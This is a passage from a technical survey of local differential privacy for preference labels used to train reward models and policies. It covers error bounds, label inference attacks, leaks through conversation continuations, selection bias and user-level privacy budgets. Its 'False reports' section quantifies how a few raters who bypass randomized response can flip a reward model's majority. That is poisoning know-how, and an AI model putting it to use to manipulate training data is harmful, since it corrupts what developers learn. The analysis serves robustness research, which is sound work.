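The exponential lower bound doesn't apply directly to reward models, because it assumes noiseless labels. The Bradley–Terry model allows raters to disagree and uses the logistic loss. Dagan and Feldman mention logistic regression as an easier case. An earlier one-round method brings the loss within α of the best possible with about α^(−O(log log(1/α))) raters, which grows faster than any polynomial in 1/α but far more slowly than an exponential. According to Su and colleagues, the number of raters also contains a factor of (4/ε)^(O(log(1/α))), so the method needs many more raters when privacy is strong.

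The problem becomes hard again if raters almost never disagree. Suppose the difference vectors v have length 1 and θ has length B. Every reward difference is then at least ρB in size, and a rater contradicts the majority with probability at most e^(−ρB). If ρB is well above the logarithm of the number of raters, the data will probably contain no contradictions. The labels then look just like those of a linear separator, and the lower bound applies. This could describe comparisons of correct and incorrect answers to simple questions, but not most questions of taste, so the theorem is only an analogy for typical preference data.

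Some of the positive results are closer to reward models. Su and colleagues list a one-round method for generalized linear models, which include Bradley–Terry with linear rewards. If the features are Gaussian and the collector has about d/α² public unlabeled items, the method estimates θ to within α with about d³/(α²ε²) raters for small ε. When the raters' own items are public, Chowdhury and colleagues' method needs about d/(α²ε²) raters, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the rewards. For 20 weights, the first method therefore needs about 400 times as many raters. No one has ruled out a better method that closes this gap while keeping the items hidden.

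### When only a few features matter

A stronger comparison is available if most of the weights are zero. Wang and Xu, in *On Sparse Linear Regression in the Local Differential Privacy Model*, study numerical responses of the form

response = v·θ + noise,

where each of the d features is +1 or −1 with equal probability and at most k of the weights differ from zero. Without privacy, the squared error in θ is of order k·log d/n.

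If only the responses are private, Wang and Xu show that the best one-round method has a squared error of order

k·log d/(nε²).

If the features are private too, no one-round method can guarantee an error below order d·log d/(nε²), even when only one weight is nonzero. Querying the raters in sequence lowers this bound only to d/(nε²).

To find the relevant features, the collector can estimate the correlation between the response and each feature. If the features are public, the collector can use one noisy response from each rater to estimate all d correlations, and the large number of candidates adds only a logarithmic factor. If the features are hidden, each rater's report must cover all d features under one privacy budget, so every correlation estimate is noisier.

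With d = 2,048 features, ten of them relevant, ε = 0.5 and all constants set to 1, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 30,000 raters if the features are public and about 6 million if they are hidden and there is only one round. Wang and Xu's lower bound holds even when the collector knows the distribution of the features. Knowing the distribution can keep the number of raters from growing exponentially, but the collector needs to know which rater judged which item to avoid the factor of d.

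These theorems are about numerical responses, but the lower bound probably applies to preference labels too. With features like Wang and Xu's, multiplying the label (coded as +1 or −1) by v gives a product that contains all the information a comparison provides about θ. If only one feature matters, this product averages zero in every coordinate except that one, so the collector again has to search for one coordinate among d.

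Real reward models may not be sparse. A reward based on a short list of qualities people can interpret, such as a response's length, its politeness and whether it cites a source, might well depend on only a few of them. But the coordinates of a language model's embedding have no such meanings, and there is no obvious reason for most of their weights to be zero.

### From the reward to the policy

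A language model trained on the reward is called a policy because it is a rule for choosing a response to each prompt. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that for linear models, training with a reward model and training without one, as in DPO, both reduce to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression. Errors in θ therefore carry over to the policy.

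Suppose first that the policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If the estimated reward difference between two responses is wrong by δ, picking the wrong one can lose up to δ in true reward. The loss therefore falls as 1/√n, the same rate as the error in the estimated reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from the original language model, π_ref. The policy π maximizes

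average reward − λ·KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref·e^(r/λ). A small error in the reward r changes these probabilities only slightly, and near the optimum a slight change costs very little.

Suppose the original model finds two responses equally likely, their true reward difference is 1, and λ = 1. The best policy then chooses the better response 73.1 percent of the time. If the estimated difference is 1.2, the policy chooses it 76.9 percent of the time and loses 0.0037 on the penalized objective. If the estimate is 1.4, the loss is 0.0137, nearly four times as much for twice the error. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared error in the reward, so it falls as 1/n.

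Wu and colleagues prove this for label LDP, with rewards that need not be linear. Their method first fits a reward by maximum likelihood, taking the flips into account. It then subtracts a safety allowance from the reward of any response that resembles little of the training data, so that the policy doesn't chase rewards that are high only by mistake. Finally, it computes the penalized policy from the adjusted reward. For ε up to 1 and a fixed λ, the gap between this policy and the best one is of order

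1/((e^ε − 1)²n),

up to logarithmic factors and factors that describe the rewards and the data. They also prove that under label LDP no method can guarantee a faster rate.

Weng and colleagues study the reward alone, with no penalty in the final score. Their method trains the policy directly on the flipped comparisons, and its gap is of order

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(log|Π|/n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This rate is slower because the objective is different. In both cases, the effective sample size is again n·tanh²(ε/2). Wu and colleagues' lower bound contains both rates, and the slower one takes over when λ is very small, because the policy then behaves almost as if there were no penalty.

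Both bounds also depend on coverage, meaning how often the original model wrote responses like those the best policy would write. If an excellent response is a thousand times more likely under the best policy than under the original model, few raters will have judged anything like it. Wu and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable when comparisons are collected in advance. Flipping the labels also makes each of the few relevant comparisons less informative.

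Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves can help, because raters then judge the responses that the policy currently favors. In Wu and colleagues' version, the total loss over T rounds grows only as log T, multiplied by 1/tanh²(ε/2) for privacy, but they note that it requires too much computation for large classes of rewards. Weng and colleagues' version changes only the loss function of an existing algorithm. All of these results are for methods that protect only the label, so they provide no guarantee for a policy trained on hidden items.

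### False reports

Label LDP makes a reward model more vulnerable to people who submit false labels. Weng and colleagues suppose that someone can replace a fraction α of the labels with anything. This adds a term of order α to the policy's gap if it happens before randomized response, but the term is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) times larger if it happens afterwards. That factor is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* had already found that replacement after randomized response is the harder case for linear models.

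The collector rescales all the reports to undo the random flipping, which also magnifies the effect of false ones. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer the second response, and 2 percent of reports come from people who want the first to win. If these people give false answers to an honest randomizer, the estimated preference probability falls from 0.70 to 0.69. But raters control their own devices and can bypass the randomizer. If the same 2 percent always send a 0, a vote for the first response, the estimate falls to 0.67 at ε = 1 and to just under 0.50 at ε = 0.1, which reverses the majority. A voting site that anyone can join would be easy to manipulate this way.

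Weng and colleagues' method for this problem uses a squared loss on the corrected labels and can be run without knowing α or when the tampering happened. Their bounds contain α where earlier ones contained √α. For α = 0.02, that is 0.02 instead of 0.14. Their appendix also states a bound for the penalized objective in which the effect of tampering vanishes as n grows. That can't be right if the tampered fraction stays the same, because more data doesn't help distinguish a false majority from a real one. Their lemma implies a term of order α² that doesn't shrink.

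### An experiment with a language model

Weng and colleagues report no experiments, but Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 38,821 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They privatized the labels with randomized response and trained a reward model with a linear layer on top of the language model, first training only that layer and then the whole network. Training the whole network does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only labels that are already randomized. They then trained the policy with PPO and a penalty of λ = 0.1.

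The table gives each model's win rate on the test set. The last column shows how many unprotected labels would be as informative as the flipped ones, if raters split evenly.

| Model | ε | Win rate | Equivalent unprotected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 53.8% | – |
| Trained on flipped labels | 0.1 | 53.0% | 97 |
| Trained on flipped labels | 0.5 | 55.4% | 2,300 |
| Trained on flipped labels | 2 | 60.7% | 22,500 |
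| DPO without privacy | – | 70.4% | 38,821 |

Training on the labels at ε = 0.1 did not improve the model, which is unsurprising if they carried only as much information as about 97 ordinary labels. The small improvement at ε = 0.5 could be chance, since each win rate comes from 2,313 test comparisons and has a standard error of about one percentage point. Only the model at ε = 2 clearly beat the starting point, and at that budget 88 percent of the reports are true.

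The gap to the last row doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because DPO is a different training method. Wu and colleagues suggest that the flipping and their cautious policy training both held their model back, but they didn't separate the two effects by running their method on the true labels. The flipped labels at ε = 2 retained more than half of the information in the originals, yet the model achieved less than half of DPO's improvement. PPO training was also short, with 500 rounds of 16 responses each and at most 64 tokens per response, so part of the shortfall may be unrelated to privacy.

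## When the prompt gives away the answer

A reward model can learn only if preference labels depend on the item, so that η(x) varies. The same dependence helps an observer guess a rater's label. Under label LDP the item is public, so anyone who knows how people usually answer it can make this guess without seeing the report. This is harmless if the guess rests only on what most people prefer, but it is a privacy failure if the public part of the data contains traces of the rater's own answer.

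### Guessing labels from public items

In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define a label inference attack as a method that guesses every training label from the public items and whatever the developer releases, such as a trained model. The attacker may also know the preference probabilities, perhaps from a separate dataset. In the simplest case, the researchers measure the attack by the expected share of labels it guesses correctly.

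They prove that no ε, however small, can keep this share below a fixed limit under 100 percent for every dataset. If the item fully determines the label, an attacker who knows the rule gets every label right without using the release.

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can learn it from the reports. Suppose 10,000 raters judge one item, another 10,000 judge a second, and everyone who sees the same item gives the same answer. At ε = 0.1, each report matches the rater's answer with probability 52.5 percent. But the share of matching reports among 10,000 has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so the majority report on each item is almost certainly right. The attacker can then assign each of the 20,000 raters the majority answer for the item they saw.

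Wu, Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple attack in which they ran a trained model on its own training items and used its predictions as guesses for the labels. With labels protected at ε = 0.1, the attack recovered up to 96.2 percent of the labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and up to 86.9 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The private labels contributed little to those results. Both came from training methods that began with prior information about which labels were likely for each image. Without that information, the attack recovered at most 23 percent of the labels on MNIST and 19 percent on CIFAR-10. The two successful models were also about as accurate on new images, whose labels were not used in training, so their accuracy came from general patterns, such as the shape of a handwritten 7, rather than from the labels particular people had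 supplied.

### What one report adds

Wu, Zhou and colleagues therefore compare an attack with the best guess anyone could make from the item and the preference probabilities alone. They call the difference in accuracy the attacker's advantage and prove that under label differential privacy it is at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε) = tanh(ε/2),

which is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. To see why, imagine replacing one rater's label with a fixed value before the release. The release then contains nothing about that rater's answer, so no attack on it can beat the best guess from the item. Differential privacy ensures that the replacement changes the chance of a correct guess by at most tanh(ε/2). The proof assumes that each label is independent of all the other items and labels.

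Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own report adds to what an observer can infer about them from the population. If 95 percent of raters prefer a polite email to a rude one, an observer can be 95 percent sure of a given person's preference even if that person never took part.

Jiang and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of odds, which a report can multiply or divide by at most e^ε. An observer who is 95 percent sure of the label from the prompt alone has odds of 19 to 1. At ε = 1, a matching report raises them to about 52 to 1, or 98 percent, and a contrary report lowers them to about 7 to 1, or 87 percent. The table gives this case and three others at ε = 1.

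| Certainty from the prompt alone | After a matching report | After a contrary report | Increase in correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 points |
| 70% | 86.4% | 46.2% | 3.1 points |
| 95% | 98.1% | 87.5% | None |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.3% | None |

The last column follows from a theorem in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024). With randomized response, the increase is the smaller of η and 1 − η, minus the probability of a flip, or zero if the result is negative. When the prompt makes one answer much more likely, no single report can change the observer's best guess. On one of the paper's datasets, the average increase at ε = 1 was 0.00095, far below the general bound of 0.46.

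The observer can still learn something when the increase is zero. In the 95 percent case, a matching report cuts the remaining doubt from 5 percent to 1.9 percent. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the change in log-odds, which is always either +ε or −ε under randomized response.

The rater who gives the unusual answer may have the most to fear. At ε = 1, that rater's device reports the unusual answer 73 percent of the time. When it does, the observer's estimate of the chance that the rater gave that answer rises from 5 percent to 12.5 percent. The observer still thinks the usual answer is far more likely, so the rater can plausibly deny having given the unusual one.

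Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, distinguish inference tasks, where the features fully determine the label, from prediction tasks, where the outcome remains uncertain. They intend label-only privacy mainly for prediction tasks. Choosing between two replies about euthanasia is a prediction task, whereas choosing between a correct and an incorrect sum is close to inference, so the choice contains little to protect.

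The prompt seems closer to predicting helpfulness judgments than to determining them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. If everyone had the same tastes and every item split raters equally sharply, about 75 percent of raters would choose the majority answer on each comparison.

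### When the baseline itself is the problem

The advantage measure takes the item as given, so it doesn't count what the item reveals about the rater. Suppose a rater begins a prompt with "I've been vegan for twenty years" and then compares two recipes, one of them with beef. An observer may again be 95 percent sure which recipe the rater chose, but this time because of what the rater wrote, which the observer wouldn't have seen if the rater hadn't taken part.

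Wu, Zhou and colleagues show that hiding the items can protect the labels better. Suppose half the prompts lead 95 percent of raters to choose the first response, and the other half lead 95 percent to choose the second. An observer who doesn't know which prompt a rater saw starts with 50 percent confidence about which response the rater chose. Full LDP at ε = 1 keeps that confidence below about 73 percent, while label LDP with a public prompt lets it reach 98 percent.

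This difference matters most when the rater wrote the prompt. If the developer assigned the prompt at random, a rater who gives the usual answer reveals only that they agree with most people.

### Testing a trained model for leaked labels

A developer testing its own reward model has to distinguish labels the model memorized from labels anyone could guess. Malek and colleagues add deliberately mislabeled examples, called canaries, to the training data. Each canary's image gives no clue to its wrong label, so an attacker who can recover that label must have learned it from the model. But too many canaries can make the model worse.

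*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the training data unchanged. After training, another model, such as an earlier version of the same one, generates a plausible substitute label for an item. The attacker sees either the true label or the substitute and guesses which one it is. If the model has leaked nothing and the substitutes are realistic, the attacker is right half the time on every item, however predictable its label. The audit overestimates the leak if the substitutes are unrealistic and underestimates it if the attacker is weak.

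Kalemaj and colleagues point out that the 2024 audit can't be converted into an estimate of ε, because its attacker starts with a different chance of success on each item. It also applies only to simple mechanisms. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that their measures are wrong if the attacker has significant side information or if several mechanisms reuse the same data.

Their audit still helps compare randomized response with a common alternative, which puts labels into random groups and releases only each group's average. The alternative can fail to protect labels when answers are predictable. If 95 percent of raters agree, a group of eight has a 66 percent chance of being unanimous, and its average then reveals every label in it. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues measured privacy by the change in log-odds, randomized response gave the best accuracy for a given level of privacy.

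Jiang and colleagues attacked models trained on HH-RLHF preference labels and scored how much the models had memorized. The score was 9.76 for ordinary DPO, 0.98 with randomized response at ε = 1, and 0.58 with their own method at the same ε. Memorization was measurable without privacy protection, and even randomized response, which simply flips some labels, removed most of it. The attack used the trained model, but anyone who can read HH-RLHF's conversations has an easier way to find most of the labels.

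### Conversations that continue from the preferred response

In HH-RLHF, each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker chose, so the next prompt contained that response. In a typical conversation with four comparisons, anyone who sees both responses at each turn can read the first three labels from the last prompt, but not the fourth.

HH-RLHF's labels are public, so this doesn't harm its participants. But a developer that collected new data in the same format under label LDP would give almost no protection to three in four labels. For the first label, the second prompt contains response a₁ if and only if the rater chose a₁, so the likelihood ratio is infinite, whatever ε the device used to report the label.

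PRISM has a similar leak. Kirk and colleagues explain that participants scored up to four responses to their opening message, each from a different language model. The highest-scoring model then supplied all later responses, with ties broken at random. Anyone who learns which model continued the conversation therefore knows which opening response scored highest or tied for highest, but not the exact scores or the order of the other responses. Participants had to continue for at least one more turn, so every complete conversation contains this clue.

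Withholding the later turns from the public doesn't solve the problem, because in the local model the rater doesn't trust the collector either. The collector usually runs the language model, which uses the conversation so far to generate the next response. The collector therefore learns the rater's choice as soon as the conversation continues.

The gap also affects a published guarantee. To prove that their method protects a whole dataset, Jiang and colleagues compare two datasets that differ only in one label. But in an HH-RLHF conversation, a different first choice would also have changed the second prompt. The theorem is correct for fixed text, but the method can't hide the first label from someone who reads the second prompt, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the prompts.

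One fix is to continue the conversation from the response that the randomized label names. The next prompt then reveals nothing about the choice beyond what the report already reveals. Picking the response with a separate coin toss would produce more unwanted turns without adding privacy, because the device sends the report anyway.

At ε = 1, 27 percent of turns continue from the response the rater rejected. A conversation with four comparisons has three such continuations, so 61 percent of such conversations contain at least one unwanted turn. This share is 86 percent at ε = 0.1 and 5 percent at ε = 4. Paid annotators might accept this, but someone who came to a chatbot for help probably wouldn't.

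Continuing from the randomized label also doesn't control what the rater writes next. A rater who sees the conversation continue from the response they rejected might type "no, the other one", which reveals the true label. Even a vaguer reaction can break the guarantee. Suppose raters complain 60 percent of the time when this happens, and 10 percent of the time when the conversation continues from the response they preferred. An observer who started with even odds should be 73 percent sure of the true label after a report at ε = 1. If the rater doesn't complain, the observer can be 86 percent sure.

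A follow-up message can reveal more than the preference. Cho and Sun paraphrase an HH-RLHF conversation in which someone mentions trouble sleeping. One response suggests a regular schedule and less caffeine, and the other recommends a prescription sedative. If the person next writes that they have already tried cutting out caffeine and want to know about doses, the message reveals both their likely preference and a medical detail, and randomizing the label can't protect either one.

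Asking for a comparison only at the end of a conversation is safer, because no later message can refer to it. In HH-RLHF's format, this would lose about three in four labels. Alternatively, new raters could judge stored conversations, whose follow-up messages can't depend on what those raters prefer.

### What a request for privacy reveals

Raters can also reveal private information by choosing what to hide. Ma, Jia and Yang let each person decide which details of an item stay private. They give the example of people who conceal their AIDS status only if they have been diagnosed, so hiding it suggests a diagnosis. People who understand this might instead leave the detail public and lie about it.

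Suppose 1 percent of raters have a certain disease, and 80 percent of them hide the field for it, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. An observer who sees that a rater has hidden the field should raise the probability of the disease from 1 percent to 14 percent. Seeing the choice to hide the field multiplies the odds by 16, as much as a report with ε = 2.8 could. A smaller ε for the report wouldn't help, because the device never randomized that choice.

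Ma, Jia and Yang suggest two remedies. The first is for the collector to decide in advance that certain details are private for everyone. This removes the choice, but the collector has to know which details are sensitive, and each additional private detail slows learning for all raters. Ma, Jia and Yang acknowledge that this doesn't completely solve the problem.

Their second remedy is to keep the list of hidden details on the rater's device and send only the randomized report. The collector would lose some accuracy because it could no longer use the list to decide where to divide the public coordinates. The report also seems to reveal information about the list, although Ma, Jia and Yang say that this remedy removes the risk entirely. The device sends exactly 0 for every cell that doesn't match the rater's public details, and a nonzero number for every cell that does. If each coordinate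 has ten intervals, hiding one detail leaves ten nonzero entries and hiding two leaves a hundred. The collector can therefore usually work out how much the rater hid, and often which details. A device could prevent this by sending noise for every cell, but that would lose the benefit of the public details.

The same problem arises when raters choose their own ε, if people with sensitive answers ask for more protection. *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024) studies how a trusted collector can estimate averages and frequencies when such a link exists. It also covers cases where the link is weak, as it may be for a person's region. Its algorithms are designed to keep the estimates accurate, but an observer could still draw conclusions about someone who asks for a very small ε.

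### A definition that counts correlated details

In all these cases the definition of privacy changes one part of a person's data while keeping the rest fixed, although in reality the parts vary together. Aliakbarpour, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Feature-Specific Data Protection via Bayesian Coordinate Differential Privacy*, propose a definition that takes this into account. For each coordinate i of a person's data, and for any two sets of values S and S′ that have positive probability, it requires

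P(Z ∈ R given xᵢ ∈ S) ≤ e^(bᵢ) · P(Z ∈ R given xᵢ ∈ S′)

for every set R of possible reports. The other coordinates are not fixed. They follow their actual distribution given xᵢ, so bᵢ counts everything the report reveals about xᵢ, including what it reveals through other coordinates. "Bayesian" refers to this use of a prior distribution over people's data.

Take the label as one coordinate and the public prompt as another, and count the prompt as part of what the collector receives. In the example where half the prompts favor each response by 95 percent to 5 percent, seeing the prompt multiplies the odds on the label by 19, and a report at ε = 1 multiplies them by a further 2.72. The smallest possible b for the label is therefore

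1 + ln 19 ≈ 3.9.

Even at ε = 0, b is 2.9. Only hiding or randomizing the prompt could lower it further.

If every coordinate gets at least some protection, a bound on correlation makes the definition easier to satisfy. Let q be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the other coordinates for any two sets of values of xᵢ. It is 0 if the coordinates are independent and 1 if another coordinate copies xᵢ. Suppose the whole report satisfies full LDP at ε, and changing xᵢ alone changes the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^(cᵢ). Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that bᵢ is then at most

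min{cᵢ + ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), ε}.

For ε = 2 and cᵢ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 when q = 0, about 1.0 when q = 0.1, and 1.9 when q = 0.5, so moderate correlation removes nearly all of the extra protection.

The accuracy results follow the same pattern. Suppose a collector wants the averages of ten coordinates, one of which needs a budget of b = 0.5, while an overall ε of 2 is enough for the rest. With constants set to 1, the method needs about 15 percent as many raters as giving all ten coordinates a budget of 0.5. This holds only if q is at most about 0.04, and the saving disappears as q approaches 1.

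The collector must also know a bound on q before designing the reports, which is difficult if nobody has seen the data yet. The definition isn't sufficient by itself. A report might reveal little about each of two details but still rule out one combination of them, so Aliakbarpour and colleagues recommend also requiring ordinary local differential privacy.

With guarantees of this kind, the privacy loss from several reports can also exceed the sum of their budgets. In one of their examples, a person has three independent random bits, and a single report reveals nothing about the first. The device sends one of two messages, chosen at random. The messages are identical when the first bit is 0 and different when it is 1, so someone who receives two different reports knows that the first bit is 1. Under ordinary differential privacy, two reports with budget ε each can't reveal more than a single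 report with budget 2ε could.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues extend their method to linear regression, where the label is one of the coordinates. They exempt the label from the assumption of weak correlation because a label that hardly depended on the features could not be usefully predicted from them. The method allows this exemption because it puts the label last, in the position for the coordinate that needs the least protection, but in preference learning with public prompts, the label needs the most protection.

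## Raters who choose their prompts or give many labels

The error rates so far assume that each rater gives one label and that the rater's tastes don't affect which item they see. Most of the datasets described earlier break both assumptions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, for example, wrote their own prompts and often gave many labels each. If raters choose their prompts, the developer may learn the preferences of the wrong people. If they give many labels, a single privacy budget has to cover everything each person reveals.

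### Whose preferences the labels measure

Suppose half of all raters belong to group A and half to group B. On a certain item x, 80 percent of group A prefer the second response, compared with 10 percent of group B. The preference probability among all raters is 0.45, so a narrow majority prefers the first response. But 10 percent of group A choose to ask this question, compared with 2 percent of group B. Five in six labels on x therefore come from group A, and the share that favors the second response is

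(5 · 0.8 + 1 · 0.1)/6 ≈ 0.68.

The developer would conclude that a clear majority prefers the second response.

More generally, let w be the probability that a given rater chooses x, and p the probability that this rater prefers the second response. The labels on x then estimate

E[w·p]/E[w] = η(x) + Cov(w, p)/E[w],

where the averages run over all raters. The last term is the selection bias. It is zero only if the people who choose x have, on average, the same tastes as everyone else. The number of labels doesn't appear in it, so collecting more labels can't reduce it. In the example, the squared bias is 0.054, about five times the error that a million protected labels achieved in the worked example with public items. A billion more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

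Without privacy, a developer that knew each rater's group could correct the bias by weighting each label by 1/w. A label from group B would then count five times as much as one from group A, and the weighted average would be 0.45. If raters hide their group, the developer can't compute these weights.

The raters' devices could do the weighting instead. Group A's devices would discard the label with probability 0.8, and group B's would always keep it. Every device would then send "first", "second" or "discarded" through K-ary randomized response, which protects the group and the label together. At ε = 1, this takes about eight times as many raters as a representative sample would. The developer must also know which groups matter and how often each chooses the prompt, which is hard to find out if people hide the trait.

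If only the people who ask a question will read the answer, 0.68 may be the better number to learn. The bias from letting raters choose their prompts matters when the reward model will serve other people, or when it applies what it learned on one group's prompts to another's. For example, if one group writes most of the medical prompts and another writes most of the legal ones, a difference in the groups' preferences can be mistaken for an effect of topic.

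### How much topics and tastes vary

PRISM links each prompt to a survey profile, so researchers can check whether different people ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11 percent of the estimated effects were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1 percent. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region.

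The groups still overlapped a good deal in the prompts they chose. In 84 percent of the small neighborhoods of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample would have been. A developer that can see the participants' profiles therefore has enough labels from most groups to reweight the labels.

Selection causes bias only if tastes differ too, and in PRISM they did. Kirk and colleagues report that preferences still differed when participants used identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. The participants didn't all see the same responses, so tastes may not explain all of the difference. Rankings of the language models also depended on who gave the scores. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

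Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people from the US sample choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, their choice seemed to suit the whole population slightly better on average than the model chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants less well.

These conversations date from late 2023. The researchers steered participants toward controversial subjects, so people probably disagree less about everyday requests. Personalization brought only a small gain in PRISM-X, which also suggests that people have fairly similar tastes, unless the personalized model missed most of their differences.

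### When random assignment removes the bias

If the developer assigns prompts at random, w is the same for every rater, so the covariance is zero and the labels on each item estimate the average preference of the whole pool of raters. The pipeline Chowdhury and colleagues describe can assign prompts this way.

Random assignment stops working if raters can skip prompts. Suppose the developer assigns item x at random, but half of group B skip it and nobody in group A does. Group A then supplies two-thirds of the labels, and the estimate is 0.57, which again gives the wrong majority. The developer could require an answer, although that may be unfair to people who find a prompt distressing.

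Random assignment also can't make the pool of raters representative. The labels reflect the preferences of the available raters, whether they are 20 crowdworkers or a national sample. Random assignment may also send a prompt to people who know little about its subject. Someone who has never taken a drug can judge whether an answer about stopping it is clear, but perhaps not whether it is useful. A developer that wants patients' opinions has to recruit patients and then assign the prompts to them at random.

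### One privacy budget for many labels

Suppose a rater gives m labels and the device randomizes each one separately with budget ε. Once the true labels are fixed, the reports are independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply. Changing all m labels can change the probability of the full set of reports by a factor of

e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(mε).

A rater who gives m labels, each with privacy budget ε, has a total budget of mε. PRISM-X's participants gave about 126 judgments each. At ε = 1 per label, each person's total budget would be about 126, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

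The actual leak is usually smaller than this bound, but it can still be serious. Suppose a rater labels 100 items that divide two parties as sharply as the earlier immigration example, 70 percent against 30, with independent answers within each party. At ε = 1, each report multiplies or divides the odds on the rater's party by 1.45. On average, about 59 of the 100 reports point to the right party and 41 to the other, which brings the odds to roughly a thousand to one.

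User-level privacy instead limits the total to ε, however many labels the rater gives. The simplest way to achieve it is to give each label a budget of ε/m. With n raters, the nm reports are then worth

nm · tanh²(ε/(2m)) ≈ nε²/(4m)

unprotected labels, if raters split evenly and ε/m is small. The number of labels grows in proportion to m, but the information in each one shrinks with m², so asking more questions makes the estimate worse. The table shows this for 10,000 raters with a total budget of 1.

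| Labels per rater | Budget per label | Total labels | Equivalent unprotected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 2,136 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 25 |

A hundred labels at ε = 0.01 are together worth about 1/85 as much as one label at ε = 1. Splitting the budget between two labels helps only if the total ε is above about 3.1, where a single label is already so accurate that more budget would improve it little.

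Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern for linear rewards. If the device splits the budget across m labels, their bound on the error in the weights grows in proportion to √m when m is large. The device does better to pick one of the labels at random and use the whole budget on it. This avoids the loss but discards the other labels, so the developer gains nothing by asking for more than one.

### Combining a rater's labels before adding noise

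A device can make better use of many labels if it combines them first and randomizes only the result. Suppose each rater judges 101 similar items and prefers the second response on each with probability 0.52. The majority of a rater's labels then favors the second response with probability 0.66. If each device applies randomized response to that majority at ε = 1, the share of reports favoring the second response is 0.572, compared with 0.509 if each device randomizes a single label. The developer therefore needs about one-sixtieth as many raters to tell which response is more popular.

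This works well only near an even split. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* gives a more general method. Half of the raters send noisy reports of which narrow interval contains their average label, and the collector uses these reports to find where most of the averages lie. The other raters then clip their averages to a slightly wider interval around that point and add Laplace noise scaled to its width. Averages of m labels differ by only about 1/√m, so the interval can be narrow and the noise small. Up to a logarithmic factor, the squared error is of order 1/(nmε²) for ε up to 1, as if nm different raters had each given one label.

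The logarithm and the constants matter in practice. With 10,000 raters, ε = 1 and 100 labels each, the paper's recommended interval covers 90 percent of the range from 0 to 1, and the method is less accurate than collecting one randomized label from each rater. With 1,000 labels each, the method needs about 3.6 times fewer raters than collecting one label from each.

The same paper extends the method to smooth preferences with hidden items. Adding up a rater's m labels in the earlier partition estimator would require noise that grows with m, because changing all the labels could change 2m memberships and 2m label products. The collector therefore divides the raters into groups and gives each group a different pattern of plus and minus signs over the cells. Each device multiplies its labels by the signs of their cells and averages the results, which always gives a number between −1 and 1.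 The two-stage method protects that number, and the collector combines the groups' averages to recover each cell's total. Other groups estimate the share of items in each cell in the same way.

For ε up to 1, the mean squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

(nmε²)^(−β/(β+d)) + (nm)^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This is the rate for nm raters who give one label each under full LDP. The theorem assumes that labels are bounded, η is Hölder smooth, and the density of the items stays above a positive constant. It also assumes that all nm item-label pairs are independent draws from one distribution, so raters can't differ in their tastes or their choice of prompts.

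n·min{ε², 1} must also be at least a constant times ln m + ln n. This condition is too weak, because the number of groups grows with m and would eventually exceed the number of raters.

The paper also gives a lower bound of the same order for small ε. Its proof has a gap when m is above 1, because it uses the probability that one particular item lands in a bump's cell, when any of the rater's m items could land there. The bound still seems to hold if m isn't too large. A report with a fixed privacy budget can't be informative about every cell at once, and averaging the information over the cells gives the stated rate.

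### The limit on what one rater can contribute

With a fixed number of raters, more labels from each can reduce the error only so far. Kent, Berrett and Yu (2024), in *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, consider the case where every user has unlimited data and so knows the answer exactly. Each user's device would still have to randomize that answer, so a fixed number of users could never reveal it precisely.

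The limit is mild for a single average, where the error can fall until it is exponentially small in nε². For a smooth probability density in one dimension, extra observations stop helping once each user has about (nε²)^(2β+1) of them. Applied to preference probabilities, their general lower bound implies an error of at least order

(nε²)^(−2β/d),

whatever m is. With β = 1, d = 4 and ε = 1, 10,000 raters couldn't bring the error much below 0.01, even if each of them answered questions for years.

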